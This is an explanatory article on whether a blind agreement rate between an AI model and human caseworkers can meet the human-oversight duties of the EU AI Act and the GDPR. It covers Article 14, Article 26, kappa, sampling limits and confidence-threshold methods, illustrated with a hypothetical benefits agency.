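# Can statistical agreement between a model and human reviewers meet legal requirements for human oversight of AI?

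## What the law asks for when it requires human oversight

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is the supervision of an AI system in use by people who are prepared and able to intervene to reduce its risks. The European Union's general law on AI, the AI Act of 2024, requires it for systems classed as high-risk, which carry the strictest duties of any systems the Act permits. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples, and some tools that control access to essential public services are also high-risk. Data protection law in the EU and the UK contains an older, related safeguard for people when a machine alone makes a decision about them.

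Checking decisions by hand is slow, so an organisation that makes tens of thousands of them a year has reason to look for a cheaper way to comply, such as measuring how often its model agrees with human reviewers. Suppose a benefits agency asks its caseworkers to decide a random sample of applications without seeing the model's recommendations, and the two sets of results match in 95% of cases. The agency then asks its supervisor whether this agreement counts as human oversight.

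Under the wording of the AI Act, the agreement rate can serve as evidence about risk, but the Act also requires particular people with particular powers, which no agreement rate can supply. Lawyers and researchers disagree about how much weight to give the evidence and how much to give the requirement for people, and most of that disagreement concerns a few phrases in two articles.

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

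The duties fall on the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. Here the deployer is the benefits agency. Article 14 is mainly a design rule for providers. Its first paragraph, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires them to build high-risk systems that people can oversee. The phrases "effectively overseen" and "during the period in which they are in use" matter to the agency.

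Oversight is hard to describe as "effectively" done if the person's presence makes no difference. The second phrase requires oversight while the system is in use, so a comparison that the agency ran once, before launch, does not meet it. But the paragraph requires people to oversee the system and does not say that a person must look at each output. A deployer who prefers sampling will point to that gap.

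The aim of oversight under paragraph 2 is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both when the system is used as intended and when it is misused in ways the provider could reasonably foresee. This applies in particular where risks "persist despite the application of other requirements" in the same part of the Act. One of those requirements is accuracy, and an agreement rate is most like evidence of accuracy, because if caseworkers are usually right, a model that usually matches them is usually right too. Oversight then has to deal with the risks that remain. In the agency's case, these lie in the one application in twenty on which the model and caseworker disagree, and in any that both get wrong.

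The third paragraph is more useful to the agency. It requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of ...". Providers can build the measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. If the measures must fit the risk, then proof that the risk is small should reduce the oversight required, and a well-run comparison with caseworkers is some evidence of that. This is the strongest basis in the article for relying on statistics. But the measures must also fit the system's level of autonomy. If the agency relied on its 95% agreement rate to take caseworkers off routine applications, it would make the system more autonomous and so increase the oversight required.

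Paragraph 4 turns to the overseers themselves. The provider must supply the system in such a way that they are able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output";
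- interpret the output correctly;
- decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in the system's operation or bring it to a safe halt, by a "stop" button or something similar.

The agency's study helps with the first of these if someone breaks down the results. Overseers learn about a limitation if they find out that the model and the caseworkers differ mostly over self-employed applicants. They learn much less from the 95% figure alone, and it could even mislead them about automation bias. The agency in the example hid the model's answer from its caseworkers, but if it had shown them the answer first, a 95% match might only have measured their habit of going along with it. The legal requirement on automation bias is fairly modest, since overseers must be aware of the tendency but the paragraph does not require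 proof that they have overcome it.

The fourth ability, the power to override, is hard to show with an agreement percentage, because a percentage describes a set of cases and someone must be able to reverse any single decision, such as a refusal. However, the paragraph requires only this power and does not impose a duty to review every decision. (A fifth paragraph does require two people to verify each match from certain biometric systems.) Much of the later argument about sampling concerns the difference between that power and that duty.

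Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has considered a similar case. Its non-binding *Human oversight guideline* (2025) uses an automatic system for granting aid as one of its two running examples. The guideline says that a human must be present at some point in the process and that the transfer of control to a machine cannot be total. It also says that human intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases neither possible nor desirable. An applicant could cite the first statement against a benefits agency, and the agency could cite the second in its defence. The guideline adds a rule of thumb that, other things equal, the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more demanding the verification and governance around it must be. On that view, statistical checks become more important as human control decreases, but only to compensate for the lost control, which is a weaker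 claim than the benefits agency's claim that such checks count as human oversight.

### What the deployer has to do

Article 26 sets out the agency's own duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A supervisor who received the agency's study could therefore fairly begin by asking who the overseers are, what training they received, and whether they may overrule the model without asking a manager. Even a flawless study might not include this information.

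In July 2026, legislators softened the Act's general duty on AI literacy without changing Article 26. Under the amending regulation, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, providers and deployers must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they need not guarantee any specific level of it in any individual. The softer general rule will therefore do little to protect a deployer whose overseer is untrained.

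Article 26(3) leaves the agency, as deployer, free to organise its own resources when it implements the oversight measures that the provider has indicated. It can decide how many overseers to employ, and perhaps which files they open first. But the provider sets the measures, and Article 26(1) obliges deployers to follow the instructions for use. If those instructions call for a caseworker to confirm every refusal, the agency cannot check only a sample instead, however good its figures are. It is in a much stronger position if they call for periodic checks on a sample. In practice, the answer to the agency's question may therefore depend largely on the vendor's instructions.

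Deployers must also monitor the system in operation. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk of the kind the Act defines, they must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use. Monitoring is the duty that an agreement rate suits best. An agency that repeats its comparison every month and sees agreement fall from 95% to 85% needs to act, and has probably found the problem sooner than it would have through complaints. It can sample from the logs that Article 26(6) requires it to keep, usually for at least six months. Banks and other financial institutions that already comply with the governance rules in EU financial services law count as having met the monitoring duty.

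The remaining duties concern openness more than control. Deployers of listed high-risk systems that make or help make decisions about people must tell those people that the system is being used on them. A public authority may not use a system that it finds is missing from the EU's database of registered systems. When deployers carry out the impact assessments that data protection law requires, they must use the information the provider supplies.

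### The different test in data protection law

That data protection law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Its Article 22 protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A decision is solely automated when nobody was meaningfully involved in making it. Article 22 therefore requires looking at how a particular decision was made, whereas Article 14 requires looking at the system and the people who oversee it.

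The AI Act applies to a system because of its provider's intended purpose, so a tool for deciding benefit claims can be high-risk even if an official signs the decision letters. The GDPR applies because the agency handles personal data, and Article 22 also applies if the agency lets the system decide alone. The amended Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, so the agency has to satisfy both laws.

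The 95% figure is less useful to the agency under the GDPR. Article 22 concerns whether a person took part in the individual decision. If an applicant's file was not in the sample and the refusal went out without any caseworker opening the file, no one took part, even if the model agrees with caseworkers more often than they agree with each other. The GDPR permits solely automated decisions in some circumstances, with safeguards, so the agency has not necessarily broken the law, but it has failed to show that a human was involved. Regulators and courts have since said much about what kind of involvement is enough.

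Some practitioners use the GDPR as a guide to the AI Act. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the IAPP, the privacy profession's main association, the researcher Cornelia Kutterer suggests that organisations can take cues from the GDPR when working out how oversight fits into their governance. This is sensible up to a point, since an organisation that already has people able to reconsider automated decisions has some of the staff it needs. But a person who satisfies one law does not automatically satisfy the other.

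### In the loop, on the loop, and when

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) gives the clearest account of why that assumption fails. Kevin Baum works on AI at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, and Johann Laux studies its regulation at Oxford. They define "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" by cause and effect.

A human in the loop is a person whose contribution the process needs to produce a decision. A human on the loop stands outside a process that produces decisions by default, and can prevent or change them. Baum and Laux compare the first to a gate and the second to a switch. A single software setting can determine which role a person has. If the model's refusal goes out only after a caseworker clicks "approve", the caseworker is in the loop, even if the click is routine. If the refusal goes out on Friday unless the caseworker stops it, the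 same caseworker is on the loop.

Being in the loop or on the loop does not guarantee oversight. A caseworker who approves 400 files a day without reading them is in the loop, because each decision needs their approval, but provides no meaningful oversight. Baum and Laux say a human overseer must be systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor operations consciously and intervene where necessary, so as to reduce the risks substantially. They place this role on the loop, since overseeing does not require taking part in every decision. One person can hold both roles, as when the caseworker who signs the decisions also has to watch for faults in the model, but Baum and Laux regard this as a design problem because running a process can reduce the detachment needed to judge it.

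Read this way, the wording of GDPR Article 22 suggests a human in the loop, and Article 14 of the AI Act suggests a capable human on the loop. Baum and Laux conclude that a well-built human-on-the-loop arrangement may protect people better than a perfunctory human-in-the-loop one. Article 14 therefore does not necessarily require a caseworker on every file, which helps the agency. But the agency must show that its overseers are prepared and able to act, which it has not measured. Baum and Laux present their scheme as a general taxonomy and say they do not aim to explain the Act's own terms, so a court could read Article 14 differently.

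They also separate three timings of control. Synchronous control happens while the system runs, early enough to stop a given output. Asynchronous control happens afterwards, through daily logs or weekly audits. Anticipatory control happens beforehand, when people set the limits within which the system may act and revise them in light of how it behaves. Applied to the benefits agency, the scheme looks like this:

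| Arrangement at the agency | Position of the person | Effect on the decision under review |
|---|---|---|
| A caseworker must sign every decision | In the loop | Nothing takes effect without the signature |
| Decisions go out after two days unless a caseworker stops them | On the loop, synchronous | The caseworker can change it until it goes out |
| A team checks a sample each month, after the letters have gone | On the loop, asynchronous | None; the team's findings shape later decisions |
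| Managers bar the model from refusing certain kinds of claim, and revise the list | On the loop, anticipatory | None on a given decision; the list limits which ones the model can take |

The second and third rows differ in whether a person can step in before the decision takes effect, however long that takes. A team that checks a whole month's decisions in one batch before releasing any of them still exercises synchronous control, with a delay.

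The third row is the arrangement that an agency with a good agreement rate would most like to adopt. For example, in March the model refuses a seasonal worker because it treats three months of summer wages as a steady income. The agency sends the refusal letter and stops the payments. In April the review team draws its sample, finds this file or one like it, and has the model corrected. Seasonal workers who apply in May get the right answer, but the March refusal stays in force because correcting the model doesn't change decisions already made. To undo the refusal, somebody has to reopen the file, which is a separate act under separate powers. If the file never came up in the sample, the agency may not know that it needs reopening.

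Article 14 can be read as either allowing or ruling out review of that sort. "During the period in which they are in use" could mean a system's whole service life, which would easily include monthly audits, or only the time when the system is producing decisions, in which case the audits come too late. The article also refers to the power to "override or reverse" an output in any particular situation, which weakens the case for after-the-fact sampling, especially if reviewers can only recommend changes to the model. Sampling looks defensible on the wording if they can also reopen old files and search for others with the same fault.

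The agency's original study offers weaker oversight than any arrangement in the table. It was a single comparison, and no one was monitoring the system or ready to correct it. Baum and Laux say that a choice people cannot revisit during the system's life is design and does not count as corrective involvement. A one-off agreement study used to justify switching the model on seems to count as design too. If the agency repeated the study and let managers tighten the model's limits in response, this would begin to support anticipatory control.

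Their paper's second dimension is whether people form judgments independently of a system or come to think in its terms. In one example, an intensive-care clinician has worked with an early-warning system for so long that the clinician shares its picture of a dangerous patient, even when overruling it. The same could happen to caseworkers after a few years of working with a model. They might then agree with it even on files where its answer is hidden from them, and the agency would be counting the model's influence as independent support in the 95%.

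### Dates, drafts and missing guidance

The AI Act's high-risk duties do not bind the agency yet. They were due to apply to most stand-alone systems, including those for employment and credit, on 2 August 2026, but the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. The National Law Review reports that it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. The GDPR has applied since 2018.

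Legislators changed the dates but not the text of Article 14. They also let the Commission limit certain requirements, including Article 14, for some AI in regulated products where the product's own safety law protects people at least as well. This power does not cover hiring tools or benefit systems. Under separate transitional rules, many older systems come under the Act only if their design changes significantly. But providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

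The law firm Arthur Cox reports that under those draft guidelines, from May 2026, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is classed as high-risk, because it cannot change the purpose and area for which the provider intends the system. An agency therefore could not take a system out of the high-risk class by having a caseworker work beside the model. A summary in the Open Legal Blog Archive's *High risk AI system guidance published* (2026) adds that human involvement may still matter when a provider claims one of the Act's exemptions. Unless an exemption applies, a system in the high-risk class must have human oversight. The guidelines are still a draft and would not be binding even in final form, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act with authority.

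They also cover only classification. The Commission promised further guidelines on the requirements themselves, but by early December 2026 it does not appear to have issued any on Article 14. Its most recent step on deployers' duties was a draft questionnaire for assessing a system's impact on fundamental rights. The Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, dated 16 November 2026, invites comments until 15 January 2027.

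Technical standards might have filled the gap. The Act presumes that a system meets a requirement if it conforms to a harmonised standard covering that requirement. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, and the EU publishes them in its Official Journal. The bodies missed their deadlines of April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, records that one standard, on quality management, came out that month and that the rest were still in development. The draft that covers human oversight, prEN 18229-1, is among those unfinished.

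So a supervisor who receives the agency's 95% agreement figure has no official test to compare it with. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, describes possible tests, from a simple checklist to costly experiments on how well oversight works in practice. The agency's study is also an experiment, but it measures how often a model and some caseworkers reach the same result. An experiment on oversight would show a wrong decision to the people assigned to catch it and record what they did.

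## What an agreement rate and a sample can show

The benefits agency's 95% is a blind agreement rate, because its caseworkers did not see the model's output. If they had seen each recommendation before approving or changing it, the share they approved would be an acceptance rate. A supervisor might not be able to tell from a summary which rate it gives.

Only the blind rate is an independent check. A caseworker who has not seen the model's answer can match it only by reaching the same result from the file or by chance, and chance matters more here than it might seem. An approval is weaker evidence because it counts the same whether the caseworker worked through the file or glanced at it.

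The gap between the two rates can be very large. For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) paid 410 crowdworkers to label excerpts from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. On one set of 200 excerpts, workers who did not see GPT-4's suggested labels chose only 40% of them, by majority vote of five. Among workers who saw the suggestions first, the figure was between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. Seeing the suggestions did not save time. The researchers also graded GPT-4 against each set of human labels using the F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly added labels and has a maximum of 1. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of workers who saw no suggestions and 0.79 against those of workers who did, although its own labels were the same both times.

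Crowdworkers interpreting conversations may be easier to sway than trained caseworkers applying benefit rules. But *The LLM Effect* (2024) reports a similar shift among expert annotators, whose agreement with a model averaged 43.9% when they worked alone and 71.5% when they saw its suggestions. An agency that has only an acceptance rate doesn't know how much the model's suggestions sway its own staff, so it can't calculate the blind rate and has to run the blind study to measure it.

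### When refusals are rare

Suppose the model decides 10,000 claims, and reviewers blindly re-decide a random 400 of them with these results:

| | Reviewer grants | Reviewer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Model grants** | 370 | 10 |
| **Model refuses** | 10 | 10 |

The two agree on 380 of the 400 claims, or 95%. Another random 400 would give a slightly different figure, so statisticians attach a confidence interval, which here runs from about 92% to 97%. If the agency drew many such samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate for all 10,000 claims. (This 95% is unrelated to the 95% agreement rate.) The study therefore estimates overall agreement quite well, and the agency can be fairly sure that the true rate isn't as low as 85%.

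The bottom row of the table is much less reassuring. The model refused 20 claims, and reviewers would have granted 10 of them. Projected to all 10,000 claims, that is about 500 refusals, of which about 250 are disputed, though the interval around the 250 is wide, from roughly 140 to 450. The reviewers have identified 10 of these claimants. A caseworker would probably have granted the claims of the other 240 or so, but the agency doesn't know who they are. A disputed refusal may still be correct, since the reviewer may have made the mistake, but an agency would struggle to defend a refusal letter by saying that its own staff agree with such letters half the time.

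A machine that granted every claim without reading it would have done just as well on the headline figure. Reviewers granted 380 of the 400 claims, so that machine would also agree with them 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, subtracts the agreement that two deciders would reach by chance if each kept to their own overall rate of granting and refusing:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

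The model and the reviewers each granted 95% of claims and refused 5%. If they had decided at random at those rates, they would have agreed on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%, of claims. Their observed agreement was 95%, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.47. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A machine that granted every claim would score 0.

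Real data show the same pattern. *CoworkerBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents as office coworkers, uses a language model to judge whether an agent has passed each check. Human reviewers who judged blind agreed with the model on 92.9% of 1,622 answers, with a kappa of 0.70, but most of the judgments were passes. The model had passed the agent in 29.5% of the 234 cases where a reviewer failed it, and had failed the agent in only 3.3% of the cases where a reviewer passed it.

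Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing a balanced sample. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports a check in which two of its authors blindly labelled 100 outputs, 50 that a model had passed and 50 that it had failed. They agreed with the model on 91%, which is lower than the agency's figure, but kappa was 0.82 because chance alone would give only 50% agreement. The agency could also draw half its sample from refusals, as long as it did not quote the raw percentage as the agreement rate for all claims. If it used all 400 reviews on refusals, it could expect to identify about 200 of the 250 disputed ones, but it would learn nothing about claims the model should have refused.

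Kappa treats wrongful refusals and wrongful grants alike. It would be 0.48 if all 20 disagreements in the sample were claims that the model refused and reviewers would have granted, and also if all 20 were claims that the model granted and reviewers would have refused. Wrongful refusals deny people money they are owed, while wrongful grants cost the treasury money. Oversight under Article 14 exists to protect people, so a supervisor should care far more about wrongful refusals, and would do better to ask for the four numbers in the table than for any single score. Kappa also depends on how common refusals are, so a minimum kappa written into a rule would be harder to reach in a generous benefit scheme than in a strict one, even with equally good models.

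### What a clean sample leaves open

An agency might hope to settle the matter with a sample in which the reviewers and the model never disagree. If the true disagreement rate is p, the chance of getting 300 matches in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 300 times. That chance is still 5% when p is about 1%. So after 300 clean cases, the agency can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%, which allows up to 100 disagreements in 10,000 claims. The shortcut for this calculation is the "rule of three":

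upper limit on the rate ≈ 3 / number of clean cases

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. To bring the limit down to one in a thousand, reviewers would have to re-decide about 3,000 claims blind without any disagreement, and by then the agency would have done much of the work it wanted the model to do.

A random sample shows much less about small groups. Suppose the seasonal workers whose summer wages the model wrongly treated as a steady income make up 2% of claimants, or 200 people. A random sample of 400 claims will include about 8 of them. If the model and the reviewers agree on all 8, the exact calculation still allows a disagreement rate of up to about 31%, or 62 of the 200. (The rule of three gives 37.5%, but it is too rough for samples this small.) If the model were wrongly refusing one seasonal worker in four, a sample of eight would still contain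 no wrongful refusals one time in ten.

The agency can fix this easily once someone has thought of the group. About 60 clean cases would bring the limit for seasonal workers down to 5%. A simple random sample would need 3,000 claims to contain that many, but the agency could pull 60 seasonal workers' files directly. To do that, it has to know in advance to look at seasonal workers, and there are a great many ways to divide up claimants. Carers with two part-time jobs might be another such group, or people who have recently moved from another country. If the model got every seasonal worker's claim wrong and all others right, agreement would still be 98%, so the overall rate doesn't show which groups to check.

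### Three ways a large sample can mislead

So far the problem has been too few cases. Some errors stay hidden however many cases the reviewers decide.

Many models learn from past decisions, and past decisions contain mistakes. Suppose the agency's caseworkers have for years treated summer wages as year-round income, and the agency trained the model on their files. The model will make the same mistake. Reviewers will make it too, even if they can't see the model's output, because they also learned it from the agency's past practice. The study will record each shared mistake as a match, and a bigger sample will only narrow the interval around an agreement rate that includes these mistakes as successes. To find them, the agency needs a standard independent of its caseworkers' habits, such as the outcomes of appeals or the decisions of a panel of specialists who work from the text of the regulations.

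Reviewers also disagree with one another, and interpreting the 95% requires knowing how often. If two caseworkers deciding the same files match on 95% of them, the model disagrees with a caseworker about as often as another caseworker would. If they match on 99%, the model disagrees five times as often. The reviewers in *CoworkerBench* differed from each other on about one check in ten, so an agreement rate of 93% there is close to the rate among the reviewers themselves. The agency's study had only one reviewer decide each claim, so it needs a second to make this comparison possible.

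Even that comparison takes some care. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed three published studies in which language models and human raters had graded programmers' work. In one study, six people rated commit messages, the short notes programmers write to explain code changes, from 0 to 4. On nearly half of the messages, their scores were at least two points apart. Agreement on those messages was poor, but the overall figure gave little sign of it. Researchers usually compare a model with the raters' pooled score, but compare individual raters with each other. Pooling smooths out individual quirks, so the two results aren't directly comparable. He and colleagues instead held out each rater in turn and compared that person's scores with the pooled scores of the others, just as they did for the model. By this measure, the best model from each of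 the three studies did worse than a human overall.

Some models had seemed to do better than people on the messages and code summaries that people disputed most. When He and colleagues put a human rater in the model's place on the code summaries, the human showed the same apparent advantage. This happened because of how they picked the items. If cases are selected because certain people disagreed on them, those people will look unreliable on those cases, and almost any outsider will look better. An agency that reported its model as "more consistent than caseworkers on hard claims" could easily be making this error.

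Finally, the cases can change after the test. A sample drawn in March is evidence about claims like those in March. Later, a factory closure may bring in claimants of a kind the model has rarely seen, or parliament may change the income rules, making some previously correct answers wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) examines a related shortcut, in which developers measure an AI judge's error rates on one model's output and reuse them when it grades other models. Even moderate differences between the models could materially distort the resulting estimates. An agency would take a similar risk if it tested its system on housing claims and applied the result to disability claims. Formal guarantees do not remove this risk. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), which reviews methods that offer them, notes recent evidence that the guarantees fail under such shifts unless someone verifies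 them again.

### A test for when a model may stand in for a person

None of these numbers tells an agency how much agreement is enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, tried to replace the choice of a cut-off with a yes-or-no procedure. They designed it for researchers who want a language model to label data in place of human annotators. It runs as follows:

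1. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items, and the model labels them too.
2. The researcher sets one person aside and checks, item by item, whether the model or that person better matches the remaining people.
3. The researcher works out the share of items on which the model did at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
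4. A significance test then shows whether the model's share is convincingly above the person's share minus a margin. The margin reflects the higher cost of human labels. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
5. The researcher repeats this for each person, with a correction for running several tests at once. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

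They tried the test on ten datasets with six models of the time, including GPT-4o. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one of the prompting methods. But results varied widely within a task. Every model they tested on describing photographs of skin lesions passed on features of colour but struggled with features of shape, such as an irregular border.

The procedure is better than quoting a percentage alone because it compares the model's performance with a human colleague's. Three of its assumptions would cause problems in a benefits office.

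First, the test measures correctness against the other annotators. Calderon and colleagues assume that no set of known right answers is available, and prove that for tasks with fixed categories, a model that always predicts the majority vote gets the best possible score. A model that had learned all of the majority's mistakes would therefore get that score too. They also point out that someone could misuse the test by choosing weak annotators for the model to beat, and ask researchers to publish how well the annotators agreed with each other.

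The test also gives the model a margin because it is cheaper than human annotators. Against experts, the model can trail by almost 20 percentage points and still win. That may be sensible for a research team on a budget, but Article 14 ties oversight to risk, autonomy and the context of use, and an allowance for the cost of caseworkers is hard to fit under any of those. Calderon and colleagues do say that researchers in high-stakes fields can require the model to win against more than half of the annotators.

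The third difficulty is, again, that refusals are rare. When nearly all claims are easy grants, nearly all comparisons are ties. The machine that grants everything would differ from a given caseworker only on the roughly 5% of claims that the caseworker refuses, so it could trail by at most about five points. The smallest recommended margin is ten points, so the machine would pass with a sample of 400 claims. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version of the test for such lopsided data, and the agency would have to use it.

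The test also requires each annotator to label many items. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had 288 annotators who each rated only 10 pairs of texts, and found that the share of annotators the model beat was uninformative, since 10 ratings are too few to show that the model beat anyone. Large agencies spread files across many caseworkers, so they would often have too few ratings from each one.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a newer version by a group that includes all three designers of the original, removes some of these problems. It no longer requires the same people to label every item. The researchers draw items at random from the sample, take three human labels for each, and calculate how well the labels agree using Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, allows for chance. They then replace one of the three labels with the model's and calculate agreement again. They repeat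 this hundreds of times, and the model passes if the swap increases disagreement by less than a tenth in at least 95% of the repetitions. The machine that grants everything would fail this test. If three caseworkers agreed with one another as well as the model and reviewers do in the example, their alpha would be about 0.47, and swapping in the machine would lower it to about 0.22.

In simulations, where Omar and colleagues knew the right answers, the new test led to better decisions than the old one, and about 100 items were often enough. The agency would then need 300 caseworker decisions, fewer than the 400 in its original study, although tasks with only two possible answers need more. They also paired 18 models with 20 real datasets, and the model passed in 71 of 201 pairings. Choosing the best prompt for each model raised this to 95. Every model passed on a dataset of restaurant reviews,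 but none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where the human labels agreed very closely. On one image dataset with known answers, the test passed 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

Omar and colleagues also ran the test within groups. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when all the annotators were pooled, but only one passed in each of 13 groups by age, education, gender and race. The other three failed among Latinx annotators. These groups are made up of the people doing the labelling, whereas the agency's seasonal workers are the people being judged, but averaging hides the problem in the same way. Omar and colleagues state that their test cannot detect errors the model shares with the human annotators. The same limit applies to any comparison with those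 annotators.

### Letting the model decide only when it is confident

The alternative annotator test gives one answer for a whole task, but the agency might prefer to let the model decide the claims it handles well and have people decide the rest. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) give a method for doing this with a guarantee. Their models judged which of two AI-written texts people would prefer, but the method applies to any decision that comes with a measure of confidence.

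The user first chooses a target, such as agreement with people in at least 90% of the cases the model decides, and an acceptable risk of missing it, such as 10%. The model then decides a calibration set of a few hundred cases that people have already judged, and each decision gets a confidence score. Jung and colleagues found that models' stated confidence is too high, so they instead prompt the model several times, each time with examples of a different annotator's past choices, and average the results. The score is low when these simulated annotators disagree.

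The user then looks only at the calibration cases with very high confidence, counts the disagreements with people, and calculates an upper limit on the true disagreement rate. This uses the exact calculation behind the rule of three, extended to samples with some disagreements. If the limit is within the target, the user lowers the confidence threshold slightly and repeats the test, stopping when the limit exceeds the target. The last threshold that passed becomes the rule. In use, the model decides new cases above the threshold. Cases below it go to a stronger model with its own threshold, and if no model is confident enough, the system gives no answer.

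Suppose the agency wants at least 97% agreement on the claims it leaves to the model, which means at most 3% disagreement. Of its 400 sampled claims, 200 have very high confidence scores, and the model and reviewers disagree on 2 of them. The observed disagreement rate is 1% and the upper limit, with a 10% risk of being wrong, is about 2.6%, so this threshold passes. A lower threshold includes 300 claims with 6 disagreements. The observed rate is 2%, but the upper limit is about 3.5%, so the agency must use the stricter threshold. The model may then decide about half of all claims, and caseworkers decide the other 5,000.

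Jung and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 random splits of their data. For summaries of online posts, the models met a target of 90% agreement with people in 90.8% of runs, while deciding 55.7% of the cases. For comparisons of chatbots, they met a target of 85% in 91.0% of runs and decided 63.2% of the cases. GPT-4 agreed with people on only about 78% of these comparisons when it had to decide all of them. The method also sent back the right sort of case, since people tended to disagree with each other more on the cases that the models left undecided.

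The guarantee assumes that the calibration cases and later cases come from the same population. Jung and colleagues calibrated their method on answers from some chatbots and tested it on answers from others, and it still met its targets more than 90% of the time. This is encouraging, but switching chatbots is a mild change compared with a new income rule.

In a later paper, *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) point out that the method also assumes that higher confidence goes with fewer disagreements, and show cases where this is false. They ran the procedure on four datasets with a target of 85% agreement, which it should have met in about 90% of runs. On a dataset of judgments about helpful and harmless answers, it met the target in only 47% of runs with one sequence of models and 37% with another. They then trained a separate small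 network to score confidence. This improved results on all four datasets, but raised the success rates on that one to only 52% and 43%. An agency that relied on the method's guarantee without checking this assumption on its own claims could miss its agreement target in more than half of cases.

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) sets the threshold differently. The model compares each pair of texts twice, with the order reversed, and a different answer the second time is treated as uncertainty. With a limit of 10% on errors among accepted judgments, the actual error rate was just under 10%, and the method accepted up to 2.4 times as many judgments as simpler baselines. Its guarantee is weaker than that of Jung and colleagues, because it holds on average over many possible calibration sets, while theirs limits the risk that the user's particular set is misleading. An agency that calibrates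 once and then relies on the result to send thousands of letters would want the stronger guarantee. *SCOPE* also requires calibration cases and later cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would change nothing statistically.

Even when a guarantee holds, it covers the accepted claims as a batch. A 3% limit on 5,000 claims allows 150 disagreements, all among the claims on which the model was most confident, so no caseworker would review them. Having another AI system check the claims may not help much. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), three inexpensive language models checked the work of a decision model called JEV and repeated nearly all of its most confident errors.

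## The case that statistical evidence can be enough

An agency can accept all of these limits and still argue that its figures are enough. Caseworkers who open every file also make mistakes, and the aim of oversight under Article 14 is to reduce risk. If checking a sample reduces risk more than having caseworkers approve every file, the agency can argue that checking a sample is better oversight and should satisfy Article 14.

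### Reading Article 14 by its purpose

Article 14 ties oversight to risk and context, and it doesn't generally require a person to look at every output. Its fifth paragraph does require two people to confirm each match from certain biometric systems. Even this requirement doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A lawyer for the agency would argue that legislators would have included a similar requirement for benefits files if they had wanted a person to review every one.

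But the fifth paragraph requires the double check in addition to the ordinary measures. A benefits agency doesn't have to do the double check, but it must still take the ordinary measures, which include having people who can override a particular output. The comparison with biometric systems therefore supports the argument that nobody has to read every file, but it doesn't show that the agency can do without overseers.

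*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), written by twenty researchers from computing, psychology, philosophy and law, defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of an AI system sufficiently. It judges the effectiveness of oversight by the "reduced likelihood of occurrence and severity of harms" that the system causes, a measure that does not depend on how many files a person opened.

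They also accept that overseers may watch a system's behaviour in aggregate, and some harms are visible only that way. A caseworker who reads a decision to refuse one seasonal worker may find it plausible. Only a count would show that the model refuses seasonal workers three times as often as other people with the same yearly income. Gaube and colleagues give fairness between groups as an example of something overseers monitor across many decisions over days or weeks.

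Their definition judges oversight by how much harm the overseers prevented, so the agency's 95% agreement rate helps its case less than it first appears. A very accurate model does little harm whether or not anyone oversees it. An agreement rate describes the model, so it can't show what the overseers contributed. To use this definition, the agency needs a procedure in which someone acts on the measurement, and an estimate of how many wrong decisions that action stopped.

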